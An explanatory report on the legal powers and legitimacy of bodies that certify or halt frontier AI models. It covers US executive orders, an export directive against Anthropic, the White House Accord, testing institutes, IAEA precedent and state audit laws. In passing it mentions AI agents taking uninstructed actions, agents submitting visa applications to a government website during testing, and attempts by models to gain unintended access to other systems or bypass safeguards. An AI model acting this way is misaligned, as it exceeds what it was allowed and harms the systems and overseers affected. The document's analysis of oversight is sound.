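# Legal authority and legitimacy of bodies that certify or halt frontier AI systems

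## What certifying and halting bodies are, and what authority means

Certifying and halting bodies are organisations and officials that claim a say over whether a frontier model may be on the market. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A certifying body assesses a frontier model or the company that built it and issues a statement that others may rely on. A halting body claims the power to stop a model's training, release or operation, and its instruction to do so is a halt order, whatever form it takes. Government departments, the European Commission, state-designated auditors, private testing firms and company boards claim one role or the other. Their legal powers differ so much that an instruction from one may bind a company, while the same instruction from another is only advice.

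A developer may have to act on such an instruction before it can tell whether the sender had the authority to give it. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models for all customers that day. The government did not publish the order. Three days later, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) still had to infer which statute the order relied on from press reports of who had sent it.

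### Certificates and halt orders

A certificate may simply provide information, as when a testing firm reports its findings for customers, insurers or regulators to use as they see fit. It may also be a legal condition of sale, as it is for some goods under European Union product law. A notified body, usually a private organisation that a member state has designated, assesses the product, and the maker may not sell it without the body's certificate. Even then, the certifier gives no orders, because the legislation prohibits the sale and the certificate lifts that prohibition.

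A halt order is a command backed by a penalty. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic that "you must submit an application" for a licence before giving any foreign person access. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. This was formally a licensing requirement, but it worked as a halt order because Anthropic had no licence and no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

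Approval before release does not protect against a later order unless a law says it does. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The public launch was on 9 June, three days before the letter.

### Legal authority and legitimacy

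Legal authority is a power that the law, a contract or a corporate charter confers and that a court would recognise. A body has legitimacy if it deserves to be accepted as an authority or, in the descriptive sense that social scientists prefer, if people do accept it as one. A body can have either without the other.

Anthropic's reply to the June directive shows that a company can accept an order as legal without considering it legitimate. The company called the directive legal and obeyed it. In the same statement, it wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, and that this action did not meet those principles. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the matter, and others have doubted that the order was lawful at all. But even if a court had upheld the whole directive, Anthropic's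 complaint about secrecy and missing reasons would still stand.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the United Nations set up in August 2025, is the reverse case. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and disclose their conflicts of interest, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which is about as much formal acceptance as states give. The Panel's main product is an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". If the Panel concluded that a model was too dangerous to run, no developer would have a legal duty to act.

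The "legal standing" of a certifying or halting body is its status and powers in law. Lawyers also use "standing" to mean a person's right to bring a particular lawsuit.

### The legal terms

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a power granted by statute, so it can reach no further than the statute allows. (An EU regulation, such as the EU AI Act, is itself legislation and applies directly to companies.) Lutnick relied on one of each, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The statute, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets officials tell a company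 that it needs a licence where they see an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

An executive order is a US president's instruction to the executive branch. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, for example, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no obligation on private parties and has no penalty clause, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, and only Congress can change the definition in the statute. Some executive orders do bind companies, but their force comes from a statute or the Constitution, so a recipient should check which provision the president invokes.

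A contract binds only the people who agree to it. A developer can promise an outside evaluator access to a model, or even a veto over its release, and a court may hold the developer to that promise, but the evaluator gains no power over other developers. A public pledge is usually weaker still, but Arnold & Porter's lawyers think voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

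Delegation is the transfer of a power from the body that holds it to another that exercises it. Congress delegates to a department, a department head to a subordinate, and a state to a private certifier. A body cannot delegate a power it does not have. A body that exceeds its powers acts ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), even if its intentions are good. Export-control experts raised this doubt about the June letter. They told Reuters that customers generally use AI models by remote access, and that the export regulations do not control remote access. If they are right, the order was ultra vires even if the danger was real.

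The effect of such a defect depends on whether it makes the act void, meaning the act never had legal effect, or voidable, meaning it has effect until a court sets it aside. The difference can decide whether a company that ignored an order broke the law. The company will seldom know in advance which applies, so if it disobeys an order it believes is void, it risks a court later ruling otherwise.

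In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body had the power it used and exercised it properly. Judges do not normally ask whether they would have made the same decision. Legislatures can narrow or bar this review. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the June directive raised questions about how anyone could review it. A stay suspends an order's effect while a court decides the challenge. Without one, the challenger must normally comply in the meantime. Biometric Update puts the June shutdown at 18 days, much less than most lawsuits take. For a product with a commercial life of months, the ruling on a stay may well matter more than the final judgment.

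### Five kinds of body

The bodies that now certify or try to halt frontier models fall into five kinds, according to where their power comes from.

| Kind of body | Examples | Source of power | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public official or agency | The US Secretary of Commerce; the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models | Legislation | Command, within the limits of the legislation |
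| Designated private certifier | An EU notified body; an independent verification organization, the kind of AI auditor that California designates under its law SB 813 | Legislation, plus the official act that names the certifier | Grant or refuse a certificate |
| Evaluator working under contract | A private firm that tests a model before release | An agreement with the developer | Test and report; block a release only if the agreement provides for it |
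| Company organ | A board of directors, a safety committee, a trust with rights over the board | Company law and the corporate charter | Stop the company's own model |
| International body | The UN Scientific Panel; the International Atomic Energy Agency | A treaty or resolution, and the consent of states | Report and recommend; inspect where a state has agreed |

A body's name and ownership don't reliably show which row of the table it belongs in. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both government bodies, but they test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories (Accascina, 2026, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*). In that role they are more like contractors than regulators. The European Commission acts for 27 countries, but it belongs in the first row because EU legislation gives it direct powers over companies.

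The seniority of a body's members also does not show what legal authority it has. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the Vice President and the Defense Secretary among its members. Its task is to coordinate agencies and report within 120 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Some members run agencies with enforcement powers, but those powers remain with the agencies and do not transfer to the group.

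One arrangement can also involve several kinds of body. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, external audits and board oversight among the accord's contents, so it involves both company organs and contract evaluators. The President also signed the accord, but the commitments are voluntary, and his signature does not make the auditor a public authority.

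### International bodies

No international body can currently order a developer to stop a frontier model. The UN's AI bodies issue reports and hold discussions. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Accascina offers as the precedent for a UN role in AI, inspects under agreements that states have accepted.

The UN's second AI body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year. The Miami Herald reported that its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty. Accascina observes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Proposals to change this are at an early stage. In September, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the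 United States, China, Britain and France among the countries absent from the call. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The UN Security Council comes closest to an exception, because it can bind member states under the UN Charter when it finds a threat to international peace. It would have to work through governments, requiring them to act against the developer under their own law. The United States and China can each veto such a decision.

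In nuclear inspection, a state's consent can create binding duties. Under its Statute, the IAEA may apply safeguards, its system of checks against military diversion, to a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. The IAEA explains that a state that concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement must then declare all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The standard text of these agreements still requires the IAEA to obtain the state's agreement to the inspectors it designates, although repeated refusals can go to the Agency's Board of Governors. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have looser arrangements, which the IAEA calls voluntary offer agreements. That is an awkward precedent for AI, because an inspectorate would most need the consent of the countries with the leading laboratories.

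If a state breaks its agreement, the Board can demand a remedy, report the breach to the Security Council, cut off the Agency's assistance and recall materials supplied through it. It has no general power to close a country's own facilities. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran rejected the legal basis of the referral, which imposed no new sanctions by itself. The UK government (2025), jointly with France, Germany and the United States, took the view that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force throughout and allowed no suspension, but inspectors still could not get in.

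### The questions to ask, in order

Someone who receives a certificate or a halt order, or who has to design the body behind it, can take the problem in this order:

1. What is the source of the power? The answer should be a section of a statute, a clause of a contract or an article of a charter. A letterhead is not a source.
2. What does the power cover? It may extend to some models, acts or places and stop short of others, as the argument over "export" and remote access shows.
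3. Who may exercise it? A sound power can end up in the wrong hands, for instance those of an acting official, someone who temporarily performs the duties of a vacant office, whose time has run out.
4. Has it lapsed? Designations expire, contracts end and legislatures repeal laws.
5. What should the recipient do meanwhile? Courts take weeks or years to answer the first four questions, and the letter may demand action tonight.
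6. Does the body deserve acceptance? This comes last because a "no" here releases nobody from a valid order. It is a reason to challenge the law, to leave a voluntary scheme, or to build the next body differently.

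## Tracing a public body's power to its source

When a public body sends an order, finding the source of its power takes four steps:

1. Find the founding instrument. It may be a statute, an executive order, a charter or no more than an announcement.
2. Find the clause that confers the power in question. A statement of purpose is not enough, because a body whose mission is to keep AI safe may have no power over anybody.
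3. Check whom the clause binds. Some clauses bind outsiders such as developers, and others only direct officials.
4. Check whether a later instrument has changed the clause, or whether it has lapsed.

The word "binding" in a directive's title does not show who must follow it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue "Binding Operational Directives" on cyber defence. Those directives bind civilian federal agencies but impose no duty on software companies.

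### Why an executive order needs a statute behind it

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. The President can give orders to the executive branch because he heads it, but private companies are not part of it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Despite the emergency, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him that power.

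President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 is the main AI example of an order with a statute behind it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing certain powerful models to report on training, security, ownership of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of adversarial testing. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act authorised this requirement. Trump rescinded the order in 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

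### The review framework of June 2026

Trump's June order cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in its opening line but names no statute that would let officials compel a model review. Section 3 directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and leaves the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directs officials to design a voluntary framework, which developers could decline to use without breaking any rule in the order. Through the framework, developers "would be able to" ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its early release to trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

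Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause controls only how officials may read section 3 and doesn't forbid a licence requirement under another law. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks officials have turned the framework into a licence cannot sue on the order itself. It would have to show that the agency lacked statutory power. When the Commerce Department demanded a licence from Anthropic ten days later, it cited export-control law, which section 3(c) does not restrict.

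The signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two differences. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

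The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the framework as a test of hacking capabilities. An outsider cannot carry out the second step because there is no published clause to find. A voluntary scheme should contain no hidden duty for developers that stay out, but outsiders cannot tell what participating developers have agreed to.

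The order also led to a group that shares information about software vulnerabilities between AI developers and essential services (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, July 2026). The order's text makes industry participation in this group voluntary too.

### Two testing institutes without powers of command

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main tester of frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a bureau of the Commerce Department. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) without changing its powers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Commerce announced earlier in 2026 that it had signed agreements with frontier laboratories for the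 Center to test models before release. The Center's rights against a developer are limited to those in the agreement that developer signed.

Such an agreement also depends on the Center's ability to do the work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the Center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the President might bring the Center more money. Informal reporting changes who hears the results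 first, and perhaps the results themselves, but neither it nor more money would give the Center power over a developer, such as the authority to demand a model.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar legal position but more money. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it in 2025. Ministers created it without legislation, which they can do for a unit in their own department. Parliament has not given the Institute a statutory power to demand access to a model or to stop its release.

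The Institute's findings still matter. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from general release in the spring of 2026, a decision some people dismissed as publicity. The Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) cite that result as outside confirmation of Anthropic's concern. A developer may well delay a launch after such a finding, but the decision would be the developer's.

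### What "morally binding" means in law

The White House Accord fits on one page. Its six corporate signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring set out:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and deployment, including for attempts to gain unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
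- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Trump called these standards "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A promise that is only morally binding is not legally enforceable. A US court will normally enforce an agreement only if the parties exchanged something of value and the terms are definite enough to apply. The page describes kinds of control but does not specify how good they must be, and it says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

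Arnold & Porter think the accord could influence what counts as reasonable conduct. It could also matter under consumer law. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against a company that falsely told its customers it had an external auditor.

The companies have since accepted dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but there is no announced penalty for missing them.

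The accord may even expose its signatories to lawsuits. They promise to meet regularly to establish standards, and competitors who agree on standards together can violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence to antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. But the defence covers only agreements made under that section, and a presidential signature on a pledge does not by itself meet its requirements.

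### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff. The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers.

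None of this creates a duty for developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a White House account that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. According to Hindustan Times, the charter requires the body to study whether the law should make laboratories notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The body therefore cannot already impose such a duty.

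Its leaders nevertheless talk like regulators. They warned AI companies that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, Clayton said the government had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations patch their systems. He also said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). A company that receives such an instruction should ask which statute backs it. There may be one, since federal law makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and the June order told the Attorney General to prioritise such cases where AI is involved, but the power to prosecute them belongs to prosecutors, not the Force.

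The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise AI enforcement and deal with Clayton's group. The founding memorandum is dated 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will, among other things, coordinate cases and develop guidance on prosecutions. This could make enforcement faster and more consistent, but the department would still have to bring its cases under existing law.

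The most detailed federal guidance since the Force began work is also voluntary and leaves the decision to halt with the company. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions. One is to assess the risks before a training run and to start or resume the run only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

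### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act binds developers directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and publishes an annual report. Large frontier developers must file disclosures with the state. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

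An early summary of the Act may overstate the state's power. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition. The office has no general power to order a model off the market, unlike the European Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act.

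### The Defense Production Act and other existing statutes

If the new federal bodies have no power to command developers, an older statute might still supply it. LawAI, a legal research institute, surveyed the candidates and concluded that existing law could not support a comprehensive system for licensing frontier models. Parts of such a system might be possible, and the Defense Production Act came first in its ranking. Three of the Act's original seven titles remain:

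- Title I lets the President make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.
- Title VII collects miscellaneous powers, including section 705, which lets the government obtain information from companies.

Biden's reporting requirement appears to have rested mainly on section 705. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) accepts that the section's wording gives the requirement a plausible basis but argues that it went beyond the statute. Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and in her account presidents have lawfully used it for tangible shortages, as with Korean War production, an Alaskan pipeline and ventilators in the pandemic, whereas reports on AI models neither produce nor stockpile supplies. She also objects that the order dealt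 partly with dangers that had not yet appeared and partly with problems, such as job losses, that have no direct link to national security.

LawAI called the public arguments against Biden's order "legally dubious", including the slogan that the Act is about production and not restriction. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defence, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure. These are strong textual arguments for the order, but LawAI concedes that it was unusual. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, whereas the order demanded continuing reports. No court had ruled on the point when LawAI wrote, and the order's rescission left little to sue over.

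Even if LawAI is right, section 705 only lets the government collect information. To stop a model, the government would have to use Title I. LawAI describes how that could work: officials might allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the title. A halt order could draw on the statute's broad language but would have almost no precedent. The government has not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the pandemic it used the power to prioritise contracts to get more masks and ventilators made.

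Ball and Frazier go further and doubt that the Act could support even compulsory testing. They also reject two other statutes as a basis for compulsory review of American companies' models, because they think this would stretch the law further than courts would accept. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreign interests after declaring an emergency, and the Communications Act of 1934 gives a president powers over communications facilities in wartime and some emergencies. LawAI lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the promising authorities, but it ranks statutes by how likely the government is to use them and deliberately does not estimate whether that use would survive in court.

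The Defense Production Act also has an expiry date. Congress renewed it in 2019 for six years, to September 2025, so a company that receives an order citing it should first check whether Congress has extended it again. Congress has let the Act lapse before, in September 1990, and President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions during the Gulf War.

### The argument over voluntary review

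Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, concluded from the weakness of these statutes that if the President cannot compel testing, the government should ask for it. Under their proposal, published on 5 May 2026, a laboratory would lend the Center a model with new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If the tests showed a serious threat, the Center would tell CISA, whose director could then decide that a significant cyber incident was likely to occur imminently. That decision would open a federal fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses. Each agency would use powers it already has, and the laboratory would still control the model's release.

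Trump was due to sign a similar order on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry concern that a voluntary system could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

Frazier and Rozenshtein replied that the draft already contained the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. They conceded several drawbacks, however. A laboratory that takes part ships later than one that doesn't, and under the 90-day version the delay could be long. The Center might not keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help select early users can favor some companies over others, and a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one. They thought the cyber threat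 justified accepting these drawbacks. They argued that without a settled process, the government would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no stable rules, and that after a serious attack it would improvise something much harsher.

The disclaimer addresses Sacks's worry only as a matter of law. A review can still become compulsory in practice if refusing it harms a developer enough, as some critics say has now happened, and no clause in an executive order can prevent that. Ball and Frazier argue that laboratories would agree to review to avoid both a mandatory regime and blame for an attack after an untested release. These possible consequences of refusing give laboratories an incentive to volunteer, but they also create pressure close to what Sacks feared. However, cancelling the order would not have removed the government's power to make demands under export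 law. The June directive against Anthropic does not settle the argument, because it came while officials were still designing the voluntary framework.

### Body, instrument and power

The table applies the four steps to each arrangement as it stood in early December 2026.

| Body or arrangement | Instrument | Who is bound | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now CAISSI) | Commerce Department unit within NIST; testing agreements | Developers that sign, on the terms they sign | None of its own |
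| Federal review framework | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Federal officials; developers only if they join | None; section 3(c) disclaims licensing |
| White House Accord | One-page pledge of 29 September 2026 | Nobody in law; six companies as a matter of honour | None; leaves control with the companies |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement of 4 October 2026; charter of 15 October | Federal officials | None of its own; member agencies keep theirs |
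| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision; testing agreements | Developers that agree to testing | None |
| New York's RAISE Act office | State statute, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No general power; the Attorney General can seek penalties for reporting failures |

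## Checking what power a private certifier has been given

Anyone can certify AI systems without public authority, and the certifier's verdict then has whatever force its customers agree to give it. Some certifiers also have a legal role. How much power that role gives them depends on who designated the certifier, whether developers must hire it, and what legally changes when it passes or fails a model. In 2026 California created an official status for AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Illinois made audits compulsory but let developers choose the auditor.

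### California's SB 813, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text, chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes. The law creates the status of independent verification organization (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

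The Government Operations Agency, a state body, designates IVOs. By 1 January 2028 it must publish the application requirements and designation criteria, and settle how it will suspend or end a designation. But no clause sets a date for the first designation or expressly orders the agency to make one. The power to designate appears only in the definition of an IVO and in the instructions about applications. A court would probably find that sufficient, because the rules would otherwise have no purpose. No firm can truthfully call itself a California IVO until the agency has designated it.

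Section 8898.1(c) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify its metrics and methods, whether it has enough technical experts, whether it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Independence means that the assessed company doesn't manage the IVO, support its operations or control its conclusions. The agency only has to "consider" these points, so the statute does not expressly oblige it to reject a weak applicant. The payment rule is firmer, because an IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but may not accept terms that make the fee depend on the result.

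Two clauses state that California does not recommend or endorse any AI system or model. Neither clause covers endorsement of the IVO itself, and designation as an IVO is by definition an official finding of "demonstrated expertise". A developer could therefore fairly advertise that a state-recognised expert had assessed its model, but not that California had approved the model.

Under section 8898.4(a), nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. Failure to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. The statute does not use the word "certificate". An IVO has no right to demand documents from a developer that has not hired it. The IVO's main legal duty is to send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding.

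Section 8898.4(b) applies when someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused. The fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, and the person suing can argue that the auditor missed something. The clause does not require an IVO to have done the audit, so another firm's audit might count if it followed an identified standard. It is less clear which standards would qualify. The agency has to identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for choosing auditors, but the law does not require it to adopt a safety standard for models.

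### What the 2025 version would have allowed

McNerney's bill was originally much stronger. Under the March 2025 version, the state Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). Each applicant would have written its own plan for auditing developers and dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could have accepted or rejected a plan but not modified it. The MRO would then have certified developers' work under the plan and withdrawn certification from models that fell short.

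A certificate would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys a certified application for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The state could revoke the MRO's designation, but that would not compensate the family.

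The committee also expected MROs to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO and thought only a handful could qualify. Three advocacy groups objected that the bill privatised the state's regulatory authority while giving the Attorney General too little direction. As they read it, the Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could set strong standards and still answer to government.

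McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence. This protected developers far less, because plaintiffs in negligence cases normally have to prove a lack of care anyway. The Attorney General would also have had to write baseline requirements for the plans and rules on conflicts of interest.

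By June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and another for advanced safety. IVOs would have been "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system went well beyond the minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards.

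The rewritten bill kept the private assessor's expertise but removed the legal effect of its verdict. An MRO's certificate would have decided many lawsuits under the original bill, whereas an IVO's report is one piece of evidence that a court may find unconvincing. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 version, said courts could already do much the same by hearing that a developer had followed a good private standard and deciding what that proved.

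### California's registry of auditors

Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO that does such audits will have to register too.

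Registration is easier to get than IVO designation and shows less about the auditor. The auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and an account of its procedures. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it, and the registry must state that registration is not a state endorsement. A registration number on an audit report therefore shows only that the auditor may lawfully sell the work.

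The law does control how registered auditors behave. They may not audit systems that they materially helped to design or run, and during an audit, the people carrying it out may not negotiate for a job with the client. A former employee of the client who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before working on it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards count as meeting many of these rules. A recipient should read the statement of gaps first, since an auditor who never saw the model's safety tests can confirm very little.

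The registry does not require anyone to have an audit. In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that California had not yet enacted any of the independent-audit requirements proposed in earlier bills. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

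### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires an annual independent audit, which takes it significantly further than the Californian and New York laws on large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act has no list of approved auditors, so the developer chooses its own. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.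 The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies.

The audit covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. Each large developer must write and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the Act's requirements on the framework and related disclosures. A developer could follow a modest framework perfectly and get a clean report even if its model is dangerous.

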